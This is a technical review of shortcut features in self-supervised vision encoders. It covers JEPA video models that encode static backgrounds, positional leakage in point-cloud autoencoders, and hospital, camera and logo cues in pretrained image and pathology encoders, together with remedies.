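A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the representation of the missing or future part of an input instead of its pixels. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reason for preferring a JEPA to a masked autoencoder, which is that it favors abstract features. If the encoder omits the individual leaves on a tree, the model doesn't have to predict them.

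For video, an encoder *f* represents the current frame *x*ₜ, and a predictor *g* estimates the representation of the next one. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(f(x_t)) - f(x_{t+1})\rVert^2 + \lambda R(f(x_t))$$

The first term is the prediction error. It would be zero for an encoder that gave every frame the same representation, so the second term, *R*, prevents collapse by requiring representations to vary. Neither term specifies which features should vary. The encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target, so it can lower the loss by encoding whichever features are easy to predict.

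In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Vlad Sobal and colleagues (2022) showed how this can go wrong. They generated a million short videos of a dot moving around a square, each 17 frames long and 28 pixels wide. The predictor also received each "action", the distance and direction of the dot's next step. They added either random pixels or a CIFAR-10 photograph behind the dot. The background changed every frame in some experiments and stayed fixed within each video in others, but it always differed between videos. After training, they used a linear layer to read the dot's position from the representations.

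They tested one JEPA variant with InfoNCE, the loss used in SimCLR, and another with VICReg, which makes each number in the representation vary across videos and keeps the numbers uncorrelated.

When the background changed in every frame, both JEPA variants located the dot at least as well as a model trained to reconstruct the frames. Both failed when the background was fixed, even though the researchers tried 100 combinations of settings for each type and strength of noise. The reconstruction model still worked with fixed backgrounds up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot. Unlike the JEPA variants, however, it did badly on random pixels that changed in every frame unless the researchers retuned it.

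Sobal and colleagues describe a shortcut that reaches zero loss with VICReg while ignoring the dot. The encoder could copy 512 background pixels into its 512 outputs. The background stays the same within each video, so the predictor would only have to repeat its input. The pixels vary independently from video to video, so the representation also meets the requirement for variation and does not collapse.

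The dot's next position is also predictable, since the predictor receives the action. But a position is only two numbers, and it is much easier to produce 512 uncorrelated outputs from 784 independent pixels.

Another experiment shows that the amount of information is not the only reason. Each video had three dots in separate color channels. One followed known actions, one moved in unknown ways, and one stayed still. The table gives the error in locating each dot within a square with sides of length 1.

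| Method | Controlled dot | Unpredictable dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the center | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with InfoNCE | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Supervised | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

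Both JEPA variants learned the stationary dot's position far better than the moving dot's, although each position consists of two coordinates. Inverse dynamics, which trains the encoder so that the action taken between two frames can be inferred from its outputs, learned only the position of the dot that the actions controlled. Reconstruction did almost as well as supervised training, which is similar to the result that random bits hardly affected the autoencoder.

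These errors also include the predictor's mistakes, because the test reads positions from predicted representations of later frames. Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that they used a toy dataset, but suspect that a model trained on dashboard videos could learn cloud patterns instead of the behavior of other drivers.

### Static features in newer predictive models

In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) reproduced the failure with the moving dot and with real pendulum videos with added noise. They tested the encoder's output directly, so a weak predictor cannot explain their results.

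Gulati and Nemenman traced the problem to the negatives. The usual version takes these from other videos, each with its own background, so the background identifies the positive. When they instead took the negatives from other moments in the same video, every candidate had the same background, and errors stayed close to those of supervised training at every noise strength on both datasets.

Robinson's theorem about shared features suggests that the encoder would then discard the background and, with it, any useful object that stays still. Gulati and Nemenman measured only the moving features, so they did not test this. Their method also has trouble with noise that drifts over about the length of a video, and it needs videos in which the system passes through a wide range of states.

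The preference for static features also appears in models trained without negatives. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) studied LeWorldModel, which predicts the results of actions and prevents collapse with the same Gaussian term as LeJEPA. They trained it on simple games and used a small network to recover each game's state from the representation. The table shows the errors for Pong, where 1 is no better than guessing the average.

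| Model | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned for Pong | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Inverse dynamics | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

With its default settings, LeWorldModel's representation of Pong kept the slowly changing score but lost the positions of the ball and bats, which even a network with random weights preserved. The representation had enough room for both, since it contains 192 numbers and only six are needed to describe the positions and score. Tuning mostly solved the problem in Pong but made almost no difference in a golf game with more moving parts.

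In a third game, the error for a jumping dinosaur fell to about 0.1 early in training and then rose back to 1. The training loss did not reflect this.

MotionJEPA adds a second target, the difference between consecutive frames, which removes everything that stays still. One network encodes this difference image, and another has to predict that encoding from the representations of the two frames, so those representations must include what moved. Sobal and colleagues had suggested using such differences as the model's input, but warned that this would discard useful backgrounds. MotionJEPA uses them as an extra target, so the encoder can still represent the background.

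Karmann and colleagues also tested planning on four control tasks, with a wood-grain background that differed between runs but stayed fixed within each one. LeWorldModel succeeded in 20.4% of short runs, inverse dynamics in 77.2% and MotionJEPA in 81.8%. Combining MotionJEPA with inverse dynamics gave 86.4%.

Inverse dynamics can miss information that the agent needs but can't influence. In a test in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026), it failed to preserve such a cue because the agent acted at random, so its actions revealed nothing about the cue.

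Levy and colleagues offer a more general account of what these models keep. They prove that an ideally trained encoder with limited capacity selects the set of features *S* whose current values reveal most about their own next values:

$$\max_S \; I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

Here *Y*ₜ(*S*) stands for the values of those features at time *t*. A fixed background pattern that takes four bits to describe contributes four bits, because its next value is certain. A pattern that changes at random contributes none. A ball with 16 equally likely positions also takes four bits to describe, but it contributes two if the model can only narrow its next position down to four possibilities.

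The formula applies to whole sets of features, so an unpredictable one can still be worth keeping. Nobody can predict when a traffic light will change, but its color helps predict whether a cyclist will stop. In synthetic videos, Levy and colleagues found that a random light became easier to read from the representation as it became more useful for predicting the rest of the scene.

Sobal and colleagues also proposed a hierarchy of models. In *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), each level predicts further ahead than the one below, so the lower levels can keep fast-changing details that the higher ones drop. On a task where a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%. The simulations all used a fixed camera and background, so they did not test the failure that Sobal and colleagues found. For real robot videos, where the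 scene changes between recordings, Zhang and colleagues added inverse dynamics.

### Coordinates that reveal hidden points

A point cloud is a list of points on the surfaces of objects, usually from a depth camera or laser scanner. Each point has three coordinates and sometimes a color. Blanking out a patch of a photograph removes its content, but blanking out the colors of a group of points leaves their coordinates, which still show the shape of the surface.

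Masked autoencoders for point clouds hide whole groups of neighboring points, but most versions give the decoder the center of every hidden group because it needs a position for each one. *Applying Plain Transformers to Real-World Point Clouds* (2023) points out that these centers can already outline the object, so the decoder only has to add more points around them, which is trivial. To prevent this, the paper drops many of the groups from the decoder's input, leaving too few centers to show the outline.

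Other papers protect different parts of the network:

- **The encoder.** *Masked Autoencoders for Point Cloud Self-supervised Learning* (2022) gives the placeholders for hidden groups only to the decoder, so that their locations don't reach the encoder.
- **The decoder.** *PCP-MAE* (2024) makes the network predict the hidden centers and gives the decoder those predictions instead of the true values.

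*Mitigating Positional Leakage in 3D Masked Autoencoders for Robust Representation Learning* (2026) argues that decoders still learn to rely more on position codes than on the encoder's features, so training does little to improve the encoder.

### Sonata and the geometric shortcut

In *Sonata*, Wu, DeTone and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in methods that match views of a scene. The loss fell to a good value very early in training, which made them suspect that the task was too easy. They then picked a point on the arm of a sofa and looked for points with similar representations. These were points on surfaces facing the same way with one earlier method, and points at the same height above the floor with another.

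Wu and colleagues call this the geometric shortcut and consider it unique to 3D data. A network for point clouds uses coordinates to decide which points are neighbors, so it receives geometric information even when every other feature is hidden. The video encoders that could match patches by their position codes had a similar weakness, but those codes give only a patch's location, whereas coordinates also describe the object.

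They could not withhold the coordinates, so they made them less useful:

- **No decoder during pretraining.** Earlier networks returned to the original, dense set of points before computing the loss. Sonata computes it on the encoder's output, where each point stands for a larger region and fine geometry is less accessible.
- **Extra jitter.** Every point moves by a small random amount, and points with hidden features move further.
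- **A gradual start.** The hidden regions grow from 10 to 40 centimeters wide, and their share of the scene from 30% to 70%, during the first 5% of training. The aim is for the network to learn to use features such as color before the task becomes so hard that it falls back on coordinates.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect on ScanNet, a collection of indoor scans in which the task is to label every point as a wall, a chair or another category. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the categories. In linear evaluation, the best earlier method scored 21.8% and Sonata scored 72.5%. Features from DINOv2, an image encoder, scored 63.1% when projected onto the same points.

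The final comparison overstates the effect of the remedies, because Sonata also trained a larger network on 140,000 scenes, about six times as many as it started with. Removing the decoder before this expansion raised the score from 20.7% to 60.4%, which is much stronger evidence. But this change also increased the number of features used in training from 96 to 512, which could help a linear classifier regardless of what the network had learned.

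Fine-tuning nearly closed the gap, with Sonata scoring 79.4%, the earlier method 78.2% and a network trained from scratch 77.6%. The shortcut therefore matters most to people who want to use the encoder without retraining it, or who have few labels. With labels for 1% of the scenes, a fine-tuned Sonata scored 45.3% and a network trained from scratch scored 25.8%.

Later models combine Sonata's approach with images. *Concerto* (2025) trains on 2D and 3D data together. *Vernata* (2026) adapts Sonata's method to outdoor laser scans and uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder as a second source of targets.

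### Masks, targets and withheld positions

Masking removes nearby copies of the answer but not properties that the whole input shares. Even with 75% of a photograph hidden, a model can estimate a missing patch's average brightness well from the visible patches. Changing the target can make such a cue useless. He and colleagues standardized the target pixels of each hidden patch to the same mean and spread, so average brightness no longer helped. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 73.9% in linear evaluation and from 84.9% to 85.4% with fine-tuning. Noroozi and Favaro had standardized their jigsaw tiles in the same way, but this changed the input, whereas the encoder used by He and colleagues still receives the original brightness and can represent it.

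Predicting representations instead of pixels changes the target much more. It lets the encoder ignore random noise, which a pixel target does not, but also a moving object. A pixel target still penalizes a model that omits the object, though the penalty may be small if the object covers few pixels.

When the network can work without an input, the most direct remedy is to withhold it, as *PCP-MAE* does with the hidden centers. The side effects can be hard to foresee, because the predictor's inputs also affect what the encoder learns. Levy and colleagues trained a model on videos made of four images, in which the third image often reappeared in the fourth position. Giving the predictor the third image usually made the fourth easier to read from the encoder's representation. It also made the first image easier to read and usually made the second harder, although neither was related to the third.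 The team's theory does not explain why the effects on the first and second images were opposite.

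## Scanner, camera and logo cues in pretrained image encoders

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who controlled the training. People who download a pretrained encoder usually cannot change how it was trained, and they often use it frozen, so any cue it relies on carries over to their task.

Tests of pretrained encoders can show that a cue is present in the representation, that it affects which images the encoder treats as similar, or that it causes mistakes in a downstream task. For example, an encoder might record which camera took a photograph without confusing two birds because of it. Even when a cue causes mistakes, the pretext task may not be the reason, because the cue may be common in the data.

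### Reading the camera or hospital from a representation

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) tested 47 frozen encoders. Some were trained on ImageNet labels, some were self-supervised by matching augmented views (such as DINOv2 and MoCo v3), and some were trained on images paired with text (such as CLIP). The researchers compressed, sharpened or resized photographs, then trained a linear classifier to predict from the representation which setting they had used.

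The changes were often too small for people to notice, but with the best image-text encoders, accuracy at identifying the compression, sharpening and resizing settings of ImageNet photographs exceeded 80%. Guessing would give 17% for compression, which had six settings, and 33% for the other two. Some supervised encoders, mostly ConvNeXt models, also did well. Accuracy was generally lowest for self-supervised encoders.

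Identifying the camera is harder to test fairly, because people photograph different things with a phone than with a long lens. Ramos and colleagues therefore hid the central 95% of each photograph and used different photographers for training and testing. The classifier had to identify the camera's manufacturer using only the border, where a lens's color fringes are usually strongest. There were nine options, so guessing would give 11% accuracy. Every image-text encoder exceeded 20% and some exceeded 30%, but no self-supervised encoder exceeded 30%. The three groups of encoders differed less here than on compression, and self-supervised encoders revealed some camera settings best.

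Medical images contain similar traces. Laboratories stain and scan thin slices of tissue, and differences in stains and scanners give each hospital's images a recognizable look. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten encoders pretrained on such scans, using 2,000 small patches covering five cancer types and five medical centers. A linear classifier identified the center with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%.

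Cancer type is harder to identify than the center because some patches contain too little tissue structure to show the cancer, whereas stain affects the whole patch. An encoder can also have a low score for the center and still perform poorly on cancer type. An eleventh encoder, designed to be more robust but trained on a small collection of one kind of tissue, had an accuracy of only 69.2% on the center and 48.6% on cancer type.

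### Cues that make images look similar

A classifier can detect a cue that has little effect on the representation as a whole. To see whether cameras have a larger effect, Ramos and colleagues counted how many of each photograph's ten nearest neighbors came from the same type of camera (smartphone or conventional). The table shows the results.

| Encoder | Training | Neighbors from the same type of camera |
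|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Image-text | 70.0% |
| SigLIP | Image-text | 59.0% |
| MoCo v3 | Self-supervised | 58.3% |
| ConvNeXt | Supervised | 57.1% |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 54.1% |
| ViT | Supervised | 53.1% |

If the two types were equally common, an encoder that ignored the camera would score about 50%. These photographs were not masked, so differences in subject may explain part of the scores above that level. Apart from CLIP, the groups overlap almost completely.

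De Jong and colleagues compared the effect of the center with that of the disease. Their robustness index divides the number of neighbors with the same type of cancer by the number from the same center:

$$R = \frac{b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_N}{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_N}$$

Here *N* is the number of patches. Among the 50 nearest neighbors of patch *i*, *b*ᵢ have the same cancer type as the patch and *m*ᵢ come from the same medical center. If on average 30 neighbors shared the cancer type and 40 shared the center, the index would be 0.75.

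| Encoder | Robustness index | Accuracy on center | Accuracy on cancer type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 99.3% | 83.0% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 98.7% | 82.9% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 95.6% | 71.3% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 96.0% | 75.4% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 93.2% | 72.7% |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 95.7% | 78.6% |

(The accuracies for the two Virchow encoders use only half of their full representations.)

Virchow2 was the only encoder with an index above 1, meaning that cancer type influenced its neighbors more than the center did. A classifier could still identify the center from Virchow2's representation 95.7% of the time, more often than from Virchow's. Encoders can therefore rank differently depending on whether they are compared by how accurately a classifier identifies a cue or by how much the cue influences similarity.

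A weakness of the index is that a neighbor sharing both the cancer type and the center counts in both sums, which pulls the ratio toward 1. Each slide supplied ten patches, so up to nine of a patch's 50 neighbors could come from its own slide and share both.

In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) expanded this work into PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centers. They found that the medical center an image came from influenced all 20 encoders they tested. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that these encoders scored from 0.463 to 0.877 on PathoROB. These scores are not comparable with those in the table because PathoROB uses different images and its own version of the index. Encoders with more training data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.692.

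The differences between encoders do not seem to depend on one dataset. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) used another measure to rank 20 encoders on three benchmarks, and the rankings had a correlation of about 0.90.

### Finding a cue without suspecting it first

Counting neighbors requires a record of each image's camera or hospital. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) instead traces the similarity between two images to the parts of the images responsible for it. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintentional signals.

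They studied SimCLR, Barlow Twins (another method that matches augmented views), CLIP and PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on medical images and captions. They measured similarity by multiplying the corresponding numbers in two representations and adding up the products. A technique called layer-wise relevance propagation works backward through the network to divide each of these numbers among the parts of the image that produced it. If *r*ᵢₖ is the share of the *k*-th number that comes from part *i* of the first image, and *r*′ⱼₖ is the share from part *j* of the second, then this pair of parts contributes

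$$R_{ij} = \sum_k r_{ik}\, r'_{jk}$$

to the similarity. Suppose the representations consist of one number each, 4 for the first image and 2 for the second, so the similarity is 8. If a logo accounts for 3 of the 4 and for 1.5 of the 2, the two logos together contribute 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, more than half of the total.

Using this method, called BiLRP, Kauffmann and colleagues found that PubMedCLIP matched X-rays of COVID-19 patients largely by text printed on the images. PubMedCLIP inherited this reliance on text from CLIP, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work.

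CLIP matched two photographs of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner, a cue similar to the watermarks that can reveal a photograph's rotation. SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched them by the trucks themselves. But in photographs of people holding fish, SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the person's body, and CLIP on the face. Only a supervised network focused mainly on the fish. These explanations cover selected pairs of images, so they show which cues an encoder can use but not how often it uses them.

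### Mistakes in downstream tasks

Ramos and colleagues classified photographs by their nearest neighbors to test whether compression could cause mistakes. When they chose each photograph's compression at random, accuracy was usually slightly lower than when all the photographs had the same compression. Accuracy fell much more when compression depended on the class. If only photographs of the wrong classes shared the test photograph's compression, they could become its nearest neighbors. The effect was largest for image-text encoders and smallest for self-supervised encoders.

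Another test used photographs of 730 objects and scenes, each taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, each encoder had to find the other one of the same object or scene. All the encoders did worse when the competing photographs came from the same type of camera as the given one. One encoder fell from near-perfect accuracy to below 85%.

Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 from PubMedCLIP's representations. Its overall accuracy was 88.6%, but its false positive rate differed greatly between two sources of images. It had no false positives among the COVID-free X-rays from one American hospital. In a more varied collection assembled on GitHub, it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients without it. That figure comes from only 25 images, so the true rate could be quite different.

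The data alone could explain this result. Every positive X-ray came from the GitHub collection, and 94% of the negative ones used in training came from the hospital. Any classifier could therefore do well by learning to recognize the source. PubMedCLIP's attention to text may have made this easier, but the experiment included no supervised encoder for comparison.

In tests on ImageNet photographs, Kauffmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck or 16 kinds of fish. They then added a logo like the one on the garbage trucks to every truck photograph, and tested the fish classifiers only on photographs that included people.

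| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo test is good evidence that CLIP's reliance on logos caused mistakes, because nothing else in the photographs changed. With the logo added, the CLIP classifier mistook another vehicle for a garbage truck in 55.1% of its errors, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders.

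The fish results are harder to interpret. People appear more often with some species than others, so the researchers reweighted the species, and reweighting alone can change accuracy. SimCLR scored about the same on fish photographs without people, at 78.4%. The evidence is stronger for Barlow Twins, which scored 81.1% without people and 75.6% with them.

In pathology, de Jong and colleagues examined the neighbors that led to wrong classifications in breast and colon cancer, for which they had patches from all five centers. If the center had no influence, about a fifth of these neighbors would come from the same center as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

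Each center supplied the same number of slides for both cancers, so a link between center and disease in the test data cannot explain the result. However, it does not show how many patches the classifier would have classified correctly without the center's influence, since some may have been ambiguous anyway.

Kömen and colleagues found that these weaknesses can cause serious diagnostic errors. In an example described by BIFOLD, a classifier confidently labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier had learned to associate with healthy tissue. A classifier can learn this association when one hospital supplies mostly healthy samples and another mostly cancerous ones.

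Good accuracy on ordinary slides does not rule out such problems. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* simulated different stains and tested 306 classifiers that predict a genetic feature of tumors. The correlation between their original performance and robustness was weak, at −0.28.

### Pretext task, augmentation or data

Ramos and colleagues suspected that image-text encoders keep more traces because their training uses little augmentation. To test this, they trained CLIP-style encoders on the same 15 million photographs with and without DINOv2's color jitter, grayscale conversion and blur. These augmentations greatly reduced the traces of compression and other processing and made them much less likely to affect classification. They also tended to reduce camera traces, but less consistently.

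Because the photographs and the loss were the same in both cases, the data alone cannot explain how strongly an encoder represents these traces. But the experiment does not show that the encoders used the traces as a shortcut. A trace helps match a picture with its caption only if it is correlated with something in the caption, as might happen when photographs from one website have similar compression and similar captions. Otherwise, the encoder may keep the trace because nothing in training discourages it. Recompressing images and checking whether the encoder finds their captions less often would help distinguish these explanations.

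Methods that match two views of a photograph have a more obvious risk of a shortcut, because both views carry traces of the same camera and file. Strong augmentation makes these traces less reliable, which fits the low scores of self-supervised encoders. Moutakanni and colleagues found most color augmentation unnecessary for DINOv2, but they judged this by accuracy on standard tasks, so an encoder trained with little color augmentation might still retain more traces of the camera.

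Augmentation does not fully explain how strongly an encoder represents compression. SigLIP trains without heavy augmentation but represents compression less strongly than some other image-text encoders. Some supervised ConvNeXt encoders represent it strongly, although they were trained without a pretext task. Ramos and colleagues say they cannot be certain of the cause, partly because many encoders were trained on private data.

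Kauffmann and colleagues put more of the blame on the training objective. They argue that a person in the middle of a photograph appears in most crops, so SimCLR and Barlow Twins can match the crops without representing the fish. CLIP can use text and faces because these often help identify the right caption. The comparison with the supervised network supports this explanation for SimCLR and Barlow Twins, since all three learned from ImageNet photographs. But the supervised network was also trained on the names of the same fish, which gave it an advantage on this test. CLIP learned from different images, so its results do not separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

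An algorithm can also rely on irrelevant detail without any pretext task. Kauffmann and colleagues found that D2Neighbors, which detects manufacturing faults by comparing a photograph's pixels with those of flawless products, relied partly on fine-grained noise. When they switched to a resizing method that removed some of the noise, D2Neighbors missed 26% of faults, up from 4%.

It is still unclear why pathology encoders pick up stain and scanner cues. Two views of the same patch share a stain and scanner, so an encoder could use these cues to match the views. But images from different hospitals do look different, and such differences also affect supervised networks, so the pretext task may not be the cause. De Jong and colleagues compared pretrained encoders that differed in data, size and training method, so their results cannot separate the effect of the pretext task from that of the data.

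According to BIFOLD, pathology encoders trained with text reports were among the most robust in PathoROB, whereas image-text encoders encoded the most information about cameras and compression. This may be because pathology reports direct the encoder toward the disease and rarely mention the stain or scanner. The pathology encoders also differed in other ways, so the text may not have made them more robust.

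### Correcting a finished encoder

Kauffmann and colleagues corrected CLIP without retraining it by removing the early-layer feature maps that responded most strongly to text. Removing five raised accuracy on trucks with an added logo from 80.5% to 85.0% and left accuracy on the original photographs about the same, at 85.2%. Removing 20 lowered both scores to 81.2%, so the method can destroy useful features. It would also be a poor choice for a task that requires reading text.

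Blurring every photograph before training and use improved the fault detectors. Under the new resizing method, the score of D2Neighbors rose from 0.80 to 0.93, on a scale where 1 means no missed faults or false alarms. The score of PatchCore, which uses features from a pretrained network, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

Stain and scanner differences affect a whole image, so they are harder to remove. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* notes that Kömen and colleagues tried standardizing the stains and correcting the representations for differences between hospitals. Even combined, these methods did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across hospitals. De Jong and colleagues expected such difficulties, because hospitals treat different groups of patients and the features that identify a hospital may overlap with medically useful ones.

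Further training has given better results. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning ten encoders raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87 and also improved downstream performance. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports increases of 0.048 to 0.366, with most encoders reaching about 0.9. On one of PathoROB's datasets, however, slightly fewer of a patch's neighbors belonged to its biological class after fine-tuning.

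Strong augmentation may also help after pretraining. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, used it to train a small set of additional weights for pathology encoders. The resulting features showed fewer signs of which dataset an image came from.
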